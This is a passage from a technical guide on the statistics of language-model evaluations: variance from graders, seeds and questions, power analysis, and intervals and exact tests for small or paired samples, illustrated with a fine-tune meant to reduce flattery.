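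A server can also shift a score by a constant amount. *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026) uses the law of total variance to split the variance in scores into two parts, one from variation within each configuration of hardware and software and the other from differences between the configurations' average scores. Repeated runs on one server show only the variation within a configuration. If the flattery team tested the original model last month on one server and the fine-tune today on another, any difference between the servers would become part of the measured side effect. The simplest protection is to run both versions on the same server with the same settings, alternating between them.

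### What the grader adds

A script can check most maths answers, but teams often use a second language model to grade flattery, tone or refusals. The grader may give the same answer different scores on different occasions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of the variance in a grader model's scores was noise within the same question. This noise averages out over many questions.

A grader may also be biased, for example by scoring every answer slightly too high, and adding more questions does not reduce this bias. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compared the two effects on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. For a single graded answer, differences between the tasks contributed the most variance. But over the whole benchmark, the graders' constant biases contributed more than 94% of the variance, because averaging over many tasks had shrunk the other sources.

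Different grading models also disagree about individual texts. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), several models scored the same texts, and only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts. The rest came from some models scoring higher than others overall and from models disagreeing about particular texts.

Such a bias is a serious problem when measuring a model's true level of flattery, but it matters less when measuring a side effect. If the same grader scores both versions and is equally generous to each, the bias cancels when the team subtracts one score from the other. The grader may not be equally generous, however, if it favours a style that the fine-tune has changed, and then the difference between the scores still includes some bias.

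### How much the training run matters

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much a safety score depends on the training seed. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two collections of ordinary questions and answers, using five seeds for each combination of model and collection. They then gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, five Llama checkpoints trained on the same data with the same settings had harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82.

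Part of that 9-point range comes from chance variation in the answers. With 440 requests and a score near 0.78, repeated evaluations of one checkpoint would have a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and the scores of five equally harmful checkpoints would typically span less than 5 points. The training seed probably accounts for much of the rest. This was the widest range in the study, so a typical one is smaller. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness in every combination with every seed, so the direction of the side effect is much more certain than its size.

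Fraser and colleagues also tested single checkpoints five times each and found that the fine-tuned models generally varied more between repeats than the originals. Fine-tuning may change the prediction noise, so a team should estimate it separately for each version.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and saw no improvement in accuracy. For several weeks they blamed the training data and built five more datasets. Finally they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been trying to explain.

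The standard deviation of their three scores is 4.4 points, but three runs are too few to estimate it well. If scores from different runs follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 2 to 28 points. The distribution may not be normal, since two runs scored nearly the same and the third scored much lower. In the low run, accuracy on logic questions was about 20 points below the other two, and 41% of answers lacked the final line that the prompt requested. The seed that lowered accuracy did not disrupt the fine-tune's intended behaviour, since all three checkpoints reasoned in Greek.

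Other studies from 2026 also found that some measures vary more between seeds than others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with three recipes for controlling refusals, using two seeds for each. The largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points on the primary measure, harmful answers, but 8.0 points on a typical secondary measure of safety training, refusals of harmless requests, which was scored on the XSTest test.

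A side effect can appear in one training run and not in the next. Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. In *ufakzeka-1* (2026), an account of building a very small Turkish model, three runs of one recipe on identical data failed 3, 9 and 18 of 50 trials on a behaviour test. Chance in the answers alone would rarely produce such a wide range. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 150 small models failed to refuse. It attributed 49% of the variance to the recipe for their pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the seed of the later safety training.

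Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that variation between training runs is the error bar that matters. Wang warns against making it the general standard. He compared pairs of training runs that differed only in seed and tested whether their scores differed significantly, given the noise from questions and answers. On the nq benchmark, more pairs differed than that noise would explain, and on HellaSwag, fewer did. Wang and the other two disagree partly about whether the claim concerns a training recipe or a single checkpoint. But Wang's comparison shows that nobody can assume how large the variation between runs will be on a new measure.

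### Adding up the variances

Suppose a team compares two recipes. It trains each one *r* times, and every checkpoint attempts the same *n* questions *k* times. The variance of the measured difference *D* is then approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(D) \approx \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{A1}^2+\sigma_{A2}^2}{nkr} + \frac{\sigma_{T1}^2+\sigma_{T2}^2}{r}$$

In the question term, σ_Q² measures how much the true difference between the recipes varies from question to question. In the answer term, σ_A1² and σ_A2² are the prediction noise of the two recipes' checkpoints. In the training term, σ_T1² and σ_T2² measure how much the true average score varies between runs of each recipe. A new run can also change which questions a checkpoint gets right without changing its average. That variation shrinks as you add questions, and with one run per recipe it is part of the question term. The formula assumes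 that the server and grader treat both recipes alike.

The number of questions, *n*, appears in the first two terms but not in the third. Randomness in the answers affects each question separately, so it averages out over many questions. Wang points out that a training seed affects all the questions at once, because every answer comes from the weights that the run produced.

Now suppose that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the team trains each recipe once. Even with unlimited questions, the standard error of the difference cannot fall below

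$$\sqrt{2^2+2^2} = 2.8 \text{ points}$$

The team's own calculation may leave this out. If the team has one checkpoint per recipe and computes a paired standard error from the questions, that standard error includes only the first two terms. The next table assumes that the recipes are equally good on average and that their checkpoints disagree on 10% of questions, as in the flattery case.

| Questions | Standard error the team computes | True standard error | Chance of a "significant" difference |
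|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 points | 5.3 points | 10% |
| 500 | 1.4 points | 3.2 points | 38% |
| 5,000 | 0.4 points | 2.9 points | 76% |

With 5,000 questions, the team would report a difference between two equally good recipes in about three out of four studies. The two checkpoints really do differ, but the team would be wrong to conclude that the recipes do. Adding questions makes this error more common because it shrinks the computed standard error while the true standard error stays near 2.8 points.

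In the flattery team's comparison, the original model is a fixed checkpoint that nobody will retrain, so only the fine-tune contributes a training term. With one run, the standard error for a claim about the recipe therefore cannot fall below 2 points. A claim about the checkpoint the team plans to release has no training term, and it is the only claim whose standard error the team can estimate from its own data with a single training run.

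## Working out how many questions, repeats and training runs are needed

A team can calculate the standard error of a planned comparison from its variances. It can also work in reverse, by deciding how small a drop it needs to detect and then calculating how much data would make the standard error small enough. Statisticians call this a power analysis, because it starts from the power the team wants, which is the probability that the study detects a drop of that size if the drop exists. The usual target is 80%.

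### The number of questions

Suppose the flattery team asks both versions of its model the same *n* questions, once each. A question counts as 1 if the fine-tune lost it, −1 if the fine-tune gained it, and 0 if the result stayed the same. The average of these numbers is the measured drop. If the fine-tune had no effect, losses and gains are equally likely, and Kübler and colleagues show that the variance for one question is then the flip rate, *f*. The standard error of the measured drop is therefore √(*f*/*n*).

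The team looks only for losses, so it uses a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. In a normal distribution, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard errors above the average, so the measured drop has to exceed 1.645 standard errors to be statistically significant.

If the true drop were exactly that large, the team would detect it only half the time, because the measured drop falls short of the true one as often as it exceeds it. To reach 80% power, the true drop must be far enough above the threshold that only 20% of results fall short, which takes another 0.842 standard errors. So the smallest drop *d* that the team can detect with 80% power, called the minimum detectable effect, is

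$$d = (1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{f/n}$$

Solving for the number of questions gives

$$n = f \times \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{d}\right)^2$$

In the flattery case, 5 of 50 questions flipped, so *f* is 0.10. The margin for maths is 2 points, so the team wants to detect a drop of 0.02. The formula gives 0.10 × (2.487 / 0.02)² = 1,546, or about 1,550 questions. That is 31 times as many as the team used.

| Flip rate | To detect a 1-point drop | To detect a 2-point drop | To detect a 4-point drop |
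|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,100 questions | 770 | 190 |
| 10% | 6,200 | 1,550 | 390 |
| 20% | 12,400 | 3,100 | 770 |

Doubling the flip rate doubles the number of questions needed to detect a drop of a given size. The extra flips are losses and gains in equal number, which cancel in the average and add only noise. Kübler and colleagues found flip rates from 1.3%, when they reran the same model, to 21% for a heavily compressed one, so a team can't reuse another study's number of questions without checking the flip rate.

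Stricter tests need more questions. If the team wanted to detect gains as well as losses, it would replace 1.645 with 1.96 and need about 1,960 questions. If it tested five measures with a Bonferroni correction, it would use 2.326 and need about 2,500. The exact coin-toss test also needs a few per cent more questions than the formula gives. A team that wants to show that maths did *not* get worse by 2 points needs a different calculation.

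### What fifty questions can detect

With 50 questions and a flip rate of 10%, the standard error is 4.5 points, and a measured drop must exceed 7.4 points to be significant. If the true drop is 2 points, the measured drop has to overshoot it by 5.4 points, or 1.2 standard errors, which happens in about 12% of studies.

The minimum detectable effect is 11 points. But a drop can't be larger than the flip rate, because every question that goes from right to wrong is a flip. At a flip rate of 10%, the largest possible drop is 10 points, so the team can't reach 80% power for any drop unless the fine-tune flips more questions.

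Even these figures overstate the test's power, because the normal distribution is a poor approximation when only about five questions flip. The exact test, which needs at least five losses to detect a drop, detects a true 2-point drop in only about 4% of studies. If every flip were a loss, the drop would have to be about 13 points for the exact test to detect it 80% of the time.

A study this small also overstates the drop when it does detect it. Only measured drops above 7.4 points count as significant, so a team that detects a true 2-point drop will report it at more than three times its size. Averaged over significant results, the reported drop would be about 9.5 points, nearly five times the true one. With 1,550 questions, that average would be about 2.3 points.

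Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio. It is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. For a two-sided test with 80% power, the ratio is only 1.12. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below 50%, and when power is below 10%, a significant result is also fairly likely to point in the wrong direction.

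Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people, in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else. The 8-point difference was above the 6.5-point threshold for significance. But earlier research on births had found differences of about 1 point from most causes, and Gelman and Carlin expected the true difference to be well under that. The survey was too small to measure such an effect reliably. Even if the true difference were a full point, a significant result would overstate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

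The usefulness of such calculations is debatable. Gelman and Carlin recommended them both before and after a study, but Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, quotes Gelman as saying their value is mainly rhetorical, and is surprised that Gelman would not use the method in practice. The ratio depends on a guess about the true effect, so nobody can use it to correct a published number. It is still a good warning when planning a study. A team that looks through twenty small tests and reports the measures that changed will mostly report exaggerated side effects, which will probably shrink when someone repeats the tests.

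*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card and colleagues, 2020) applied power analysis to GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Miller cites the paper in his own work on the subject.

### Choosing the numbers to put in

The formula needs a drop and a flip rate, and the team has estimated both from its 50 questions. The team should use its estimate of the flip rate with caution and ignore its estimate of the drop.

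If the team planned for the 6-point drop it measured, the formula would give only 172 questions. With that many, the team would have just a 21% chance of detecting a 2-point drop, which it decided was large enough to matter. Gelman and Carlin warn against planning from preliminary estimates because these come from small samples, and people tend to follow up the ones that look large. They also warn that the smallest effect of practical importance may be larger than the true effect, which leads to studies that are too small. This second problem matters less for side effects, because the team doesn't need to detect a loss in maths that is smaller than the margin.

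A small pilot gives only an imprecise estimate of the flip rate. Five flips in 50 questions are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 22%, so detecting a 2-point drop could take from about 500 to 3,400 questions. The guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises estimating the sample size from a pilot and adding a margin for the pilot's uncertainty. Before the fine-tune exists, running the original model twice and counting the flips between the two runs gives a rough idea of the lowest rate to expect.

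### When repeats help

With one answer per question, the flip rate combines the question and answer terms of the earlier formula: it is approximately σ_Q² + σ_A1² + σ_A2². If each model answers every question *k* times, only the answer terms shrink, and the number of questions becomes

$$n = \left(\frac{2.487}{d}\right)^2\left(\sigma_Q^2 + \frac{\sigma_{A1}^2+\sigma_{A2}^2}{k}\right)$$

Miller gives the two-sided version. In his example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Under his assumptions, unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6, so most of the benefit comes from the first ten.

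Repeats helped much less in a study of single scores, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The study ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with two different prompts. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation for repeats to average out. For the median model, unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by at most 14%.

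That limit doesn't apply to side effects, because pairing removes most of the variation in question difficulty that dominates a single score. Suppose that in the flattery case, 0.08 of the 0.10 flip rate comes from varying answers, half from each model, and 0.02 from lasting differences between the two versions. Unlimited repeats would then narrow the interval for the difference by 55%. Zhou and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.3, and they note that answers would vary more at the higher temperatures common elsewhere.

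But repeats can only partly make up for a shortage of questions. With those same figures and only 50 questions, the minimum detectable effect for all similar questions stays at 5 points however often the team repeats them. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) illustrates this problem. Its pilot led to a recommendation of two repeats of each task, and the researchers ran 13, which gave 468 paired results per model. But they had only 36 tasks, and they hadn't used a power calculation to choose that number. For one model, the minimum detectable effect in some comparisons was still 34.9 points, so the paper treats a measured effect of 27.6 points as neither shown nor ruled out.

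### Repeated runs of an agent

When a team cares about a single task, all its data must come from repeats. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a working program that predicts which flights will leave late, and asked them to improve it. They scored each resulting program by the chance that it rates a late flight as more likely to be late than a punctual one. They ran each of three agents 52 times on a small model, GLM-5.3 Flash, and 52 times on the larger GLM-5.3.

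Runs of the same agent on the small model had a standard deviation of 0.0104. The larger model raised the average score by 0.0091, which is less than one standard deviation. To work out how many runs each version needs, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use the approximation

$$\text{runs of each} = 16 \times \frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *d* the difference to detect. The 16 is a rounded form of 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)², for a two-sided test with 80% power, and the 2 appears because both versions vary.

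| Difference to detect | Size | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model against smaller model | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best agent against worst, on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best agent against worst, on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

Smaller comparisons often gave the wrong answer. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each model once, the smaller one came out ahead 28% of the time. They also compared agents using the same model, with three runs each, and the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible samples of runs.

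The two researchers stress that these counts are not a general requirement. They picked the widest gaps after seeing the data, so the counts are smaller than a planned comparison would need. They recommend planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision. The counts also depend on the data used for scoring. On flights from a later year, the larger model's advantage fell to 0.44 standard deviations, for which the same formula would give about 83 runs of each model.

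Bjarnason and colleagues get similar numbers for a whole benchmark. The median standard deviation they observed between runs on SWE-bench Verified was 1.5 points. At that level, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes 9 runs of each, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. At the highest standard deviation they observed, 1.8 points, detecting a 1-point difference takes 51 runs of each. Each run covers all 500 tasks, so 36 runs of both agents would take 36,000 attempts, and the result would still apply only to those 500 tasks.

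### Training runs

The same formula applies to training runs when comparing two recipes, but each run takes much more compute. *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a difference of 0.16 points between two recipes on a test of tool use. Two runs of a third recipe, with different seeds, were 1.6 to 1.9 points apart, and the paper rightly treats the smaller difference as unresolved. If the spread between those two runs is typical, detecting a difference of 0.16 points would take roughly 800 to 1,100 runs of each recipe, and each run took more than a day.

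Sampling more answers doesn't reduce the noise between training runs. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) measures this noise separately and finds that most of the total noise comes from sampling answers, which takes little compute to reduce. The remaining standard deviation, between training runs, is 0.0053. With three runs of each recipe, this puts the minimum detectable effect at about 0.012, even with unlimited answers to every problem.

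The flattery team's original model stays fixed, and its training runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. To detect a 2-point drop, the team needs (2.487 × 2 / 2)² = 6.2 training runs, which means at least seven, even with unlimited questions.

All these calculations are about averages, which can hide occasional bad failures. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) trained RoBERTa-large, an older language model, many times on 2,000 examples, changing only the seed. Most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several of those did little better than guessing. The average lay between the two groups, where there were almost no runs. At that failure rate, a team that did three runs would have a 51% chance of seeing no failures, and it would need 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

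### Splitting one budget

Suppose the flattery team has $3,000. It pays $2 to write and check each new maths question, 50 cents for one answer from each of the two models, and $300 for each additional training run. It already has one checkpoint. If it trains more, every checkpoint answers all the questions, and the original model gives as many answers as all the checkpoints combined. The next table assumes the variances used above and a standard deviation of 2 points between training runs.

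| Training runs | Questions | Repeats | Smallest detectable drop, this checkpoint | Smallest detectable drop, recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1 | 2.3 points | 5.5 points |
| 1 | 750 | 4 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 250 | 20 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 400 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 92 | 1 | 6.6 | 4.7 |

For a claim about the checkpoint, the team should buy no training runs and repeat each question four times. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of repeats for a single score, and the same algebra works for a paired comparison:

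$$k = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{A1}^2+\sigma_{A2}^2}{\sigma_Q^2} \times \frac{\text{cost of a question}}{\text{cost of an answer from each model}}}$$

Here that is √(4 × 4) = 4. If the team can take questions from a large public benchmark for free, it should use as many different questions as it can, with one repeat each. Two or three repeats on part of the set are still useful for estimating the answer noise.

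A claim about the recipe needs a different split of the budget. With only one run, spending more on questions or repeats hardly improves the result. Five runs do much better, but nine leave too little money for questions. The smallest detectable drop with five runs is 3.2 points if the team already knows how much runs vary, and closer to 4 points if it has to estimate this from the same five runs. The team could not detect a 2-point drop caused by the recipe with $3,000, however it split the money.

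### When the number is out of reach

A team that can't afford 1,550 questions can choose questions that are more likely to flip. Questions that both versions always get right, or always get wrong, provide no information about a drop. Kübler and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 8B the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, ten times each at a temperature of 0.3, and removed those on which the result never changed. This nearly halved the test (their counts of removed and remaining questions don't quite add up to the total). For a strongly compressed version of the model, the flip rate was 21% on the full test and 31% on the shorter one, which kept 86% of the flips.

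The missing 14% matter more for a fine-tune than for compression. The original model was perfectly consistent on these questions, and a fine-tune could make it worse on them, for example by making it refuse a whole topic it used to handle well. Keeping a random sample of the consistent questions in the test would be safer. The drop on a selected set is also larger than the drop users would notice, so the team can't compare it directly with a 2-point margin.

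Replacing right-or-wrong marks with a graded score also reduces the number of questions needed. Kübler and colleagues found that turning graded scores into pass or fail loses information and makes their tests less effective. For multiple-choice questions that a model answers in a single token, Miller suggests recording the probability the model gives to the correct option, which removes all the answer noise. In the flattery case, that would cut the variance from 0.10 to 0.02, so about 310 questions would be enough. This method doesn't work for maths problems that the model has to reason through, but the team could give marks for correct intermediate steps in those, as long as the grader is consistent and the team cares about a loss of partial marks.

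When a team lacks the resources to repeat a training run, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the variation in scores between the last few checkpoints of a single run as a rough estimate of the noise. But those checkpoints all share one seed, so they would not reveal that a recipe fails in one run out of five.

The remaining choice is to claim less. If the team limits its claim to the 50 questions it has, the question term disappears and about 25 repeats would be enough to detect a 2-point drop. If it has only one answer to each question and no money for more, it can say that its test had a good chance of detecting a loss only if the loss was about 13 points or more.

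## Computing intervals and tests from few trials

After collecting the answers, the team computes an interval or a p-value from them. The intervals used so far extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score. They rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed, even if each score is only a zero or a one. Researchers disagree about whether tests of language models usually have enough questions for this approximation to be accurate.

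### The dispute over the central limit theorem

Miller recommends the central limit theorem for any score with finite variance and a large number of questions. He considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases. That method repeatedly resamples the observed scores and computes the interval from the spread of the samples' averages. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that specialised tests often have only tens of questions, which usually makes intervals based on the theorem too narrow.

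They checked this by simulation, where the true accuracy is known. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy, a rate called coverage. With 100 questions, intervals that should have had 95% coverage had only 92.5%. An exact calculation for the same set-up gives about 77% with 10 questions and 50% with 3.

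Much of the shortfall comes from extreme scores. When a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. When it gets nearly all of them right, the interval can extend above 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems when they computed intervals for real models on a tool-use test with 20 tasks. Scores in the middle cause less trouble. If a model's true accuracy is 80% and the test has 50 questions, the normal interval contains the true accuracy 93.8% of the time, so the flattery team's interval for its original model was only slightly too narrow.

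Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian intervals. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each true accuracy is before the test, and combines it with the data to give a posterior, which describes how plausible each one is afterwards. If the prior treats all accuracies as equally plausible, and the model gets *S* of *n* questions right, the posterior is a standard curve called

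$$\mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\ 1+n-S)$$

and the middle 95% of it is the interval. Given the prior, the true accuracy lies inside with 95% probability. A confidence interval gives no such probability for a single study, because its 95% describes many repetitions.

In the simulations, the Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage at every size. This was partly because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior, which guarantees the right average coverage. In a harder check, where the true accuracies were mostly high or mostly low, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones, and often did better.

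The two positions are closer than the second paper's title suggests. Miller recommends the theorem for large numbers of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that it usually suffices when its assumptions hold. They don't give a minimum number of questions, because it depends on the case and is hard to know in advance, so they advise using methods that work on small tests and are no worse on large ones.

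Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many more methods on simulated tests with 15 to 100 items. The simulations covered right-or-wrong marks, continuous scores and five-point ratings, and some drew on real benchmark results. Like Bowyer and colleagues, Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly all cases. For paired right-or-wrong answers, no bootstrap method reached the stated coverage even with 100 questions. The resulting software, evalstats, chooses a method to suit the data.

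They disagree about paired answers. Arawjo found that a simple adjustment of the normal interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, which got worse beyond about 125 questions. With 300 repetitions, the paired simulations measured coverage in any one scenario only to within about 1.3 points, so small differences between the better methods may be due to chance. The evalstats software reports no statistics below 15 items, and many tests of agents have fewer runs than that. Arawjo describes this cutoff as only loosely based on the simulations.

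### One proportion

For a single share, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right, both Arawjo and Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval. The normal interval calculates the standard error from the observed score, which is what goes wrong when the score is 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval instead contains every true accuracy that would put the observed score within 1.96 of that accuracy's own standard errors. For a score *s* on *n* questions, with *z* = 1.96, it runs between

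$$\frac{s+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{s(1-s)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For the flattery team's 40 right out of 50, the Wilson interval is 67% to 89%, compared with 69% to 91% for the normal interval. The Wilson interval always stays between 0% and 100%, and its width is never zero. At a true accuracy of 80% with 50 questions, its coverage is 95.1%.

The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian alternative that adds half a right answer and half a wrong answer to the data, while the uniform prior adds one of each. The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true accuracy, but this makes it wider than necessary in most cases, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval.

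A result from 2026 shows how much ten runs can establish. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. One checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the other in 6 of 10.

| Successful runs | Normal | Wilson | Jeffreys | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
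| 3 of 10 | 2–58% | 11–60% | 9–61% | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 30–90% | 31–83% | 30–85% | 26–88% |

The second checkpoint succeeded twice as often, but the Wilson intervals overlap from 31% to 60%. Overlap alone doesn't show whether two rates differ, so the comparison needs its own test. Fisher's exact test holds the total fixed at 9 successes in 20 runs and calculates the probability that chance would divide them between two equally good checkpoints at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. That probability is the p-value, here 0.37. If the first checkpoint still had 3 successes in 10, the second would have needed 9 in 10 for a p-value below 0.05.

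An interval for the difference is more informative. The hybrid score method, which Bowyer and colleagues mention as a better alternative to the normal interval, combines the two Wilson intervals. Here it runs from 12 points worse to 60 points better, so the data are consistent with a large improvement, no change or a moderate decline.

With uniform priors for both checkpoints, a Bayesian analysis gives a 90% probability that the second one has the higher true success rate. That sounds more decisive than Fisher's p = 0.37 from the same data. Part of the gap arises because Fisher's p-value counts differences in both directions; the one-sided value is 0.18. The rest arises because the test is conservative. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 proof that it is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors, which assume that one model is perfect and the other hopeless. The uniform priors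 are also flawed, because they treat the checkpoints as unrelated, although two versions of one model probably have similar success rates. The evidence favours the second checkpoint but is too weak for a team to plan on its success rate being double the first's.

### When nothing happened

Many secondary measures count rare harmful acts. Suppose the flattery team runs its fine-tuned model as an agent 20 times, and the agent never deletes a user's file. The normal interval runs from 0% to 0%. But an agent that deletes files in 5% of runs would have a 36% chance of deleting none in 20 runs.

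To find an upper bound, the team looks for the rate *r* at which 20 clean runs in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-r)^{20}=0.05$$

If 0 of 20 runs show a side effect, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true rate is 13.9%, or about one run in seven. A one-sided bound makes sense because the lower end can only be zero. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates the upper bound well, in this case giving 15%.

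| Runs without an event | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound applies only to situations like the tested ones. If no task gave the agent a reason to delete anything, even 3,000 clean runs would reveal little about how it behaves on tasks that do.

To judge a side effect, the team needs to compare two versions, and zeros on both sides are very weak evidence that the rate hasn't changed. If the original model also had 0 of 20, the fine-tune could have raised the true rate from almost nothing to 10% without causing a deletion in the 20 runs. A one-sided Fisher test would detect an increase from 0 of 20 at the 0.05 level only if the fine-tuned agent deleted files in at least 5 of its 20 runs. With 4, the p-value is 0.053.

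### Paired answers

When both versions answer the same questions, Fisher's test is the wrong one, because it treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for paired answers in 1947, which uses only the questions that flipped. His version relies on a normal approximation. Kübler and colleagues replace it with an exact calculation and look only for losses. If *m* questions flipped and *b* of them were losses, the p-value is the probability of at least *b* heads in *m* tosses of a fair coin:

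$$p=\frac{1}{2^m}\sum_{j=b}^{m}\binom{m}{j}$$

In the flattery case, *m* is 5 and *b* is 4, which gives the p-value of 0.19 found earlier. The one-sided version of McNemar's approximation gives 0.09, less than half the exact value. With so few flips, the team should use the exact test.

| Flipped questions | Smallest significant result (losses to gains) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | – |
| 5 | 5 to 0 | 0.031 |
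| 10 | 9 to 1 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 32 to 18 | 0.032 |

If the team had tested for gains as well as losses, the p-value for 5 to 0 would have doubled to 0.06, and no result with five flips could have been significant.

The exact test can produce only certain p-values, so it usually raises fewer false alarms than the 5% it allows and misses more real losses as a result. For a single paired comparison, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. This lowers the one-sided p-value in the flattery case to 0.11. It would also make 4 losses and no gains significant. But the mid-p version doesn't guarantee a false alarm rate of 5% or less, because among studies with exactly four flips, a harmless change would produce that result 6.25% of the time.

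The team also needs an interval, because a p-value does not indicate how large the loss might be. Arawjo's simulations favour a method by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary loss and one imaginary gain to the data and then applies the normal formula to *n* + 2 questions. For the flattery team, that makes 5 losses and 2 gains in 52 questions. The interval then runs from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 4, compared with a loss of 15 to a gain of 3 without the adjustment. The adjustment matters most when nothing flips, because the unadjusted interval then has no width, while the adjusted one extends 5 points in each direction.

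When a team tests several related skills, it can pool the flips. Suppose the flattery team had given both versions 50 questions on each of three skills, and found 4 losses and 1 gain in algebra, 5 losses and 2 gains in geometry, and 4 losses and 1 gain in probability. None of these results is significant alone, but together they make 13 losses and 4 gains, for which p is 0.02. Pooling works well when damage is spread over many skills, but a large unaffected set of questions can hide damage to a single skill. Kübler and colleagues therefore add two tests. One simulates how large the worst drop among the skills would be by chance, and the other, Fisher's method, combines the separate p-values.

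In experiments by Kübler and colleagues, a version of Llama-3.1 8B with weights stored in 8 bits lost only 0.11 points over 25,282 questions, and the pooled p-value was 0.21. The worst-drop test and Fisher's method both gave p-values of about 0.01, which suggests the loss was confined to a few tasks. This is only moderate evidence, because they tested 17 versions, and 17 harmless versions would produce at least one p-value that low about 20% of the time. They flag a model if any of the three tests is significant, so their rule could falsely flag up to 15% of harmless changes, though the rate was usually lower in their simulations.

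The same experiments show why the number of flips alone is a poor sign of damage. The version of that model with compressed working memory had a flip rate of 9.0%, and its small drop in accuracy was clearly significant. Another compressed version had a flip rate of 8.7%, but its losses and gains balanced and its pooled p-value was 0.60.

For graded scores, Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test. If the change had no effect, it would not matter which version produced which score on a question. They can therefore randomly swap or keep the two scores on each question, recalculate the average drop, and repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these shuffled drops that are at least as large as the observed drop.

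### Three training runs

A claim about a recipe needs one number per training run, such as the change in maths accuracy from the original model to the fine-tuned checkpoint. Three runs give three numbers, however many questions each number is based on.

The main difficulty is that the team must also estimate the spread between runs from those three numbers. If the runs happen to land close together, the estimated standard error is too small. An interval of 1.96 standard errors would contain the true average only 81% of the time, even if the results of different runs followed a normal distribution. The *t* distribution corrects for this with a larger multiplier, which depends on the number of runs:

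| Training runs | Multiplier | Interval extends, in standard deviations between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.706 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 4.303 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.776 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.262 | 0.7 |
| 17 | 2.120 | 0.5 |

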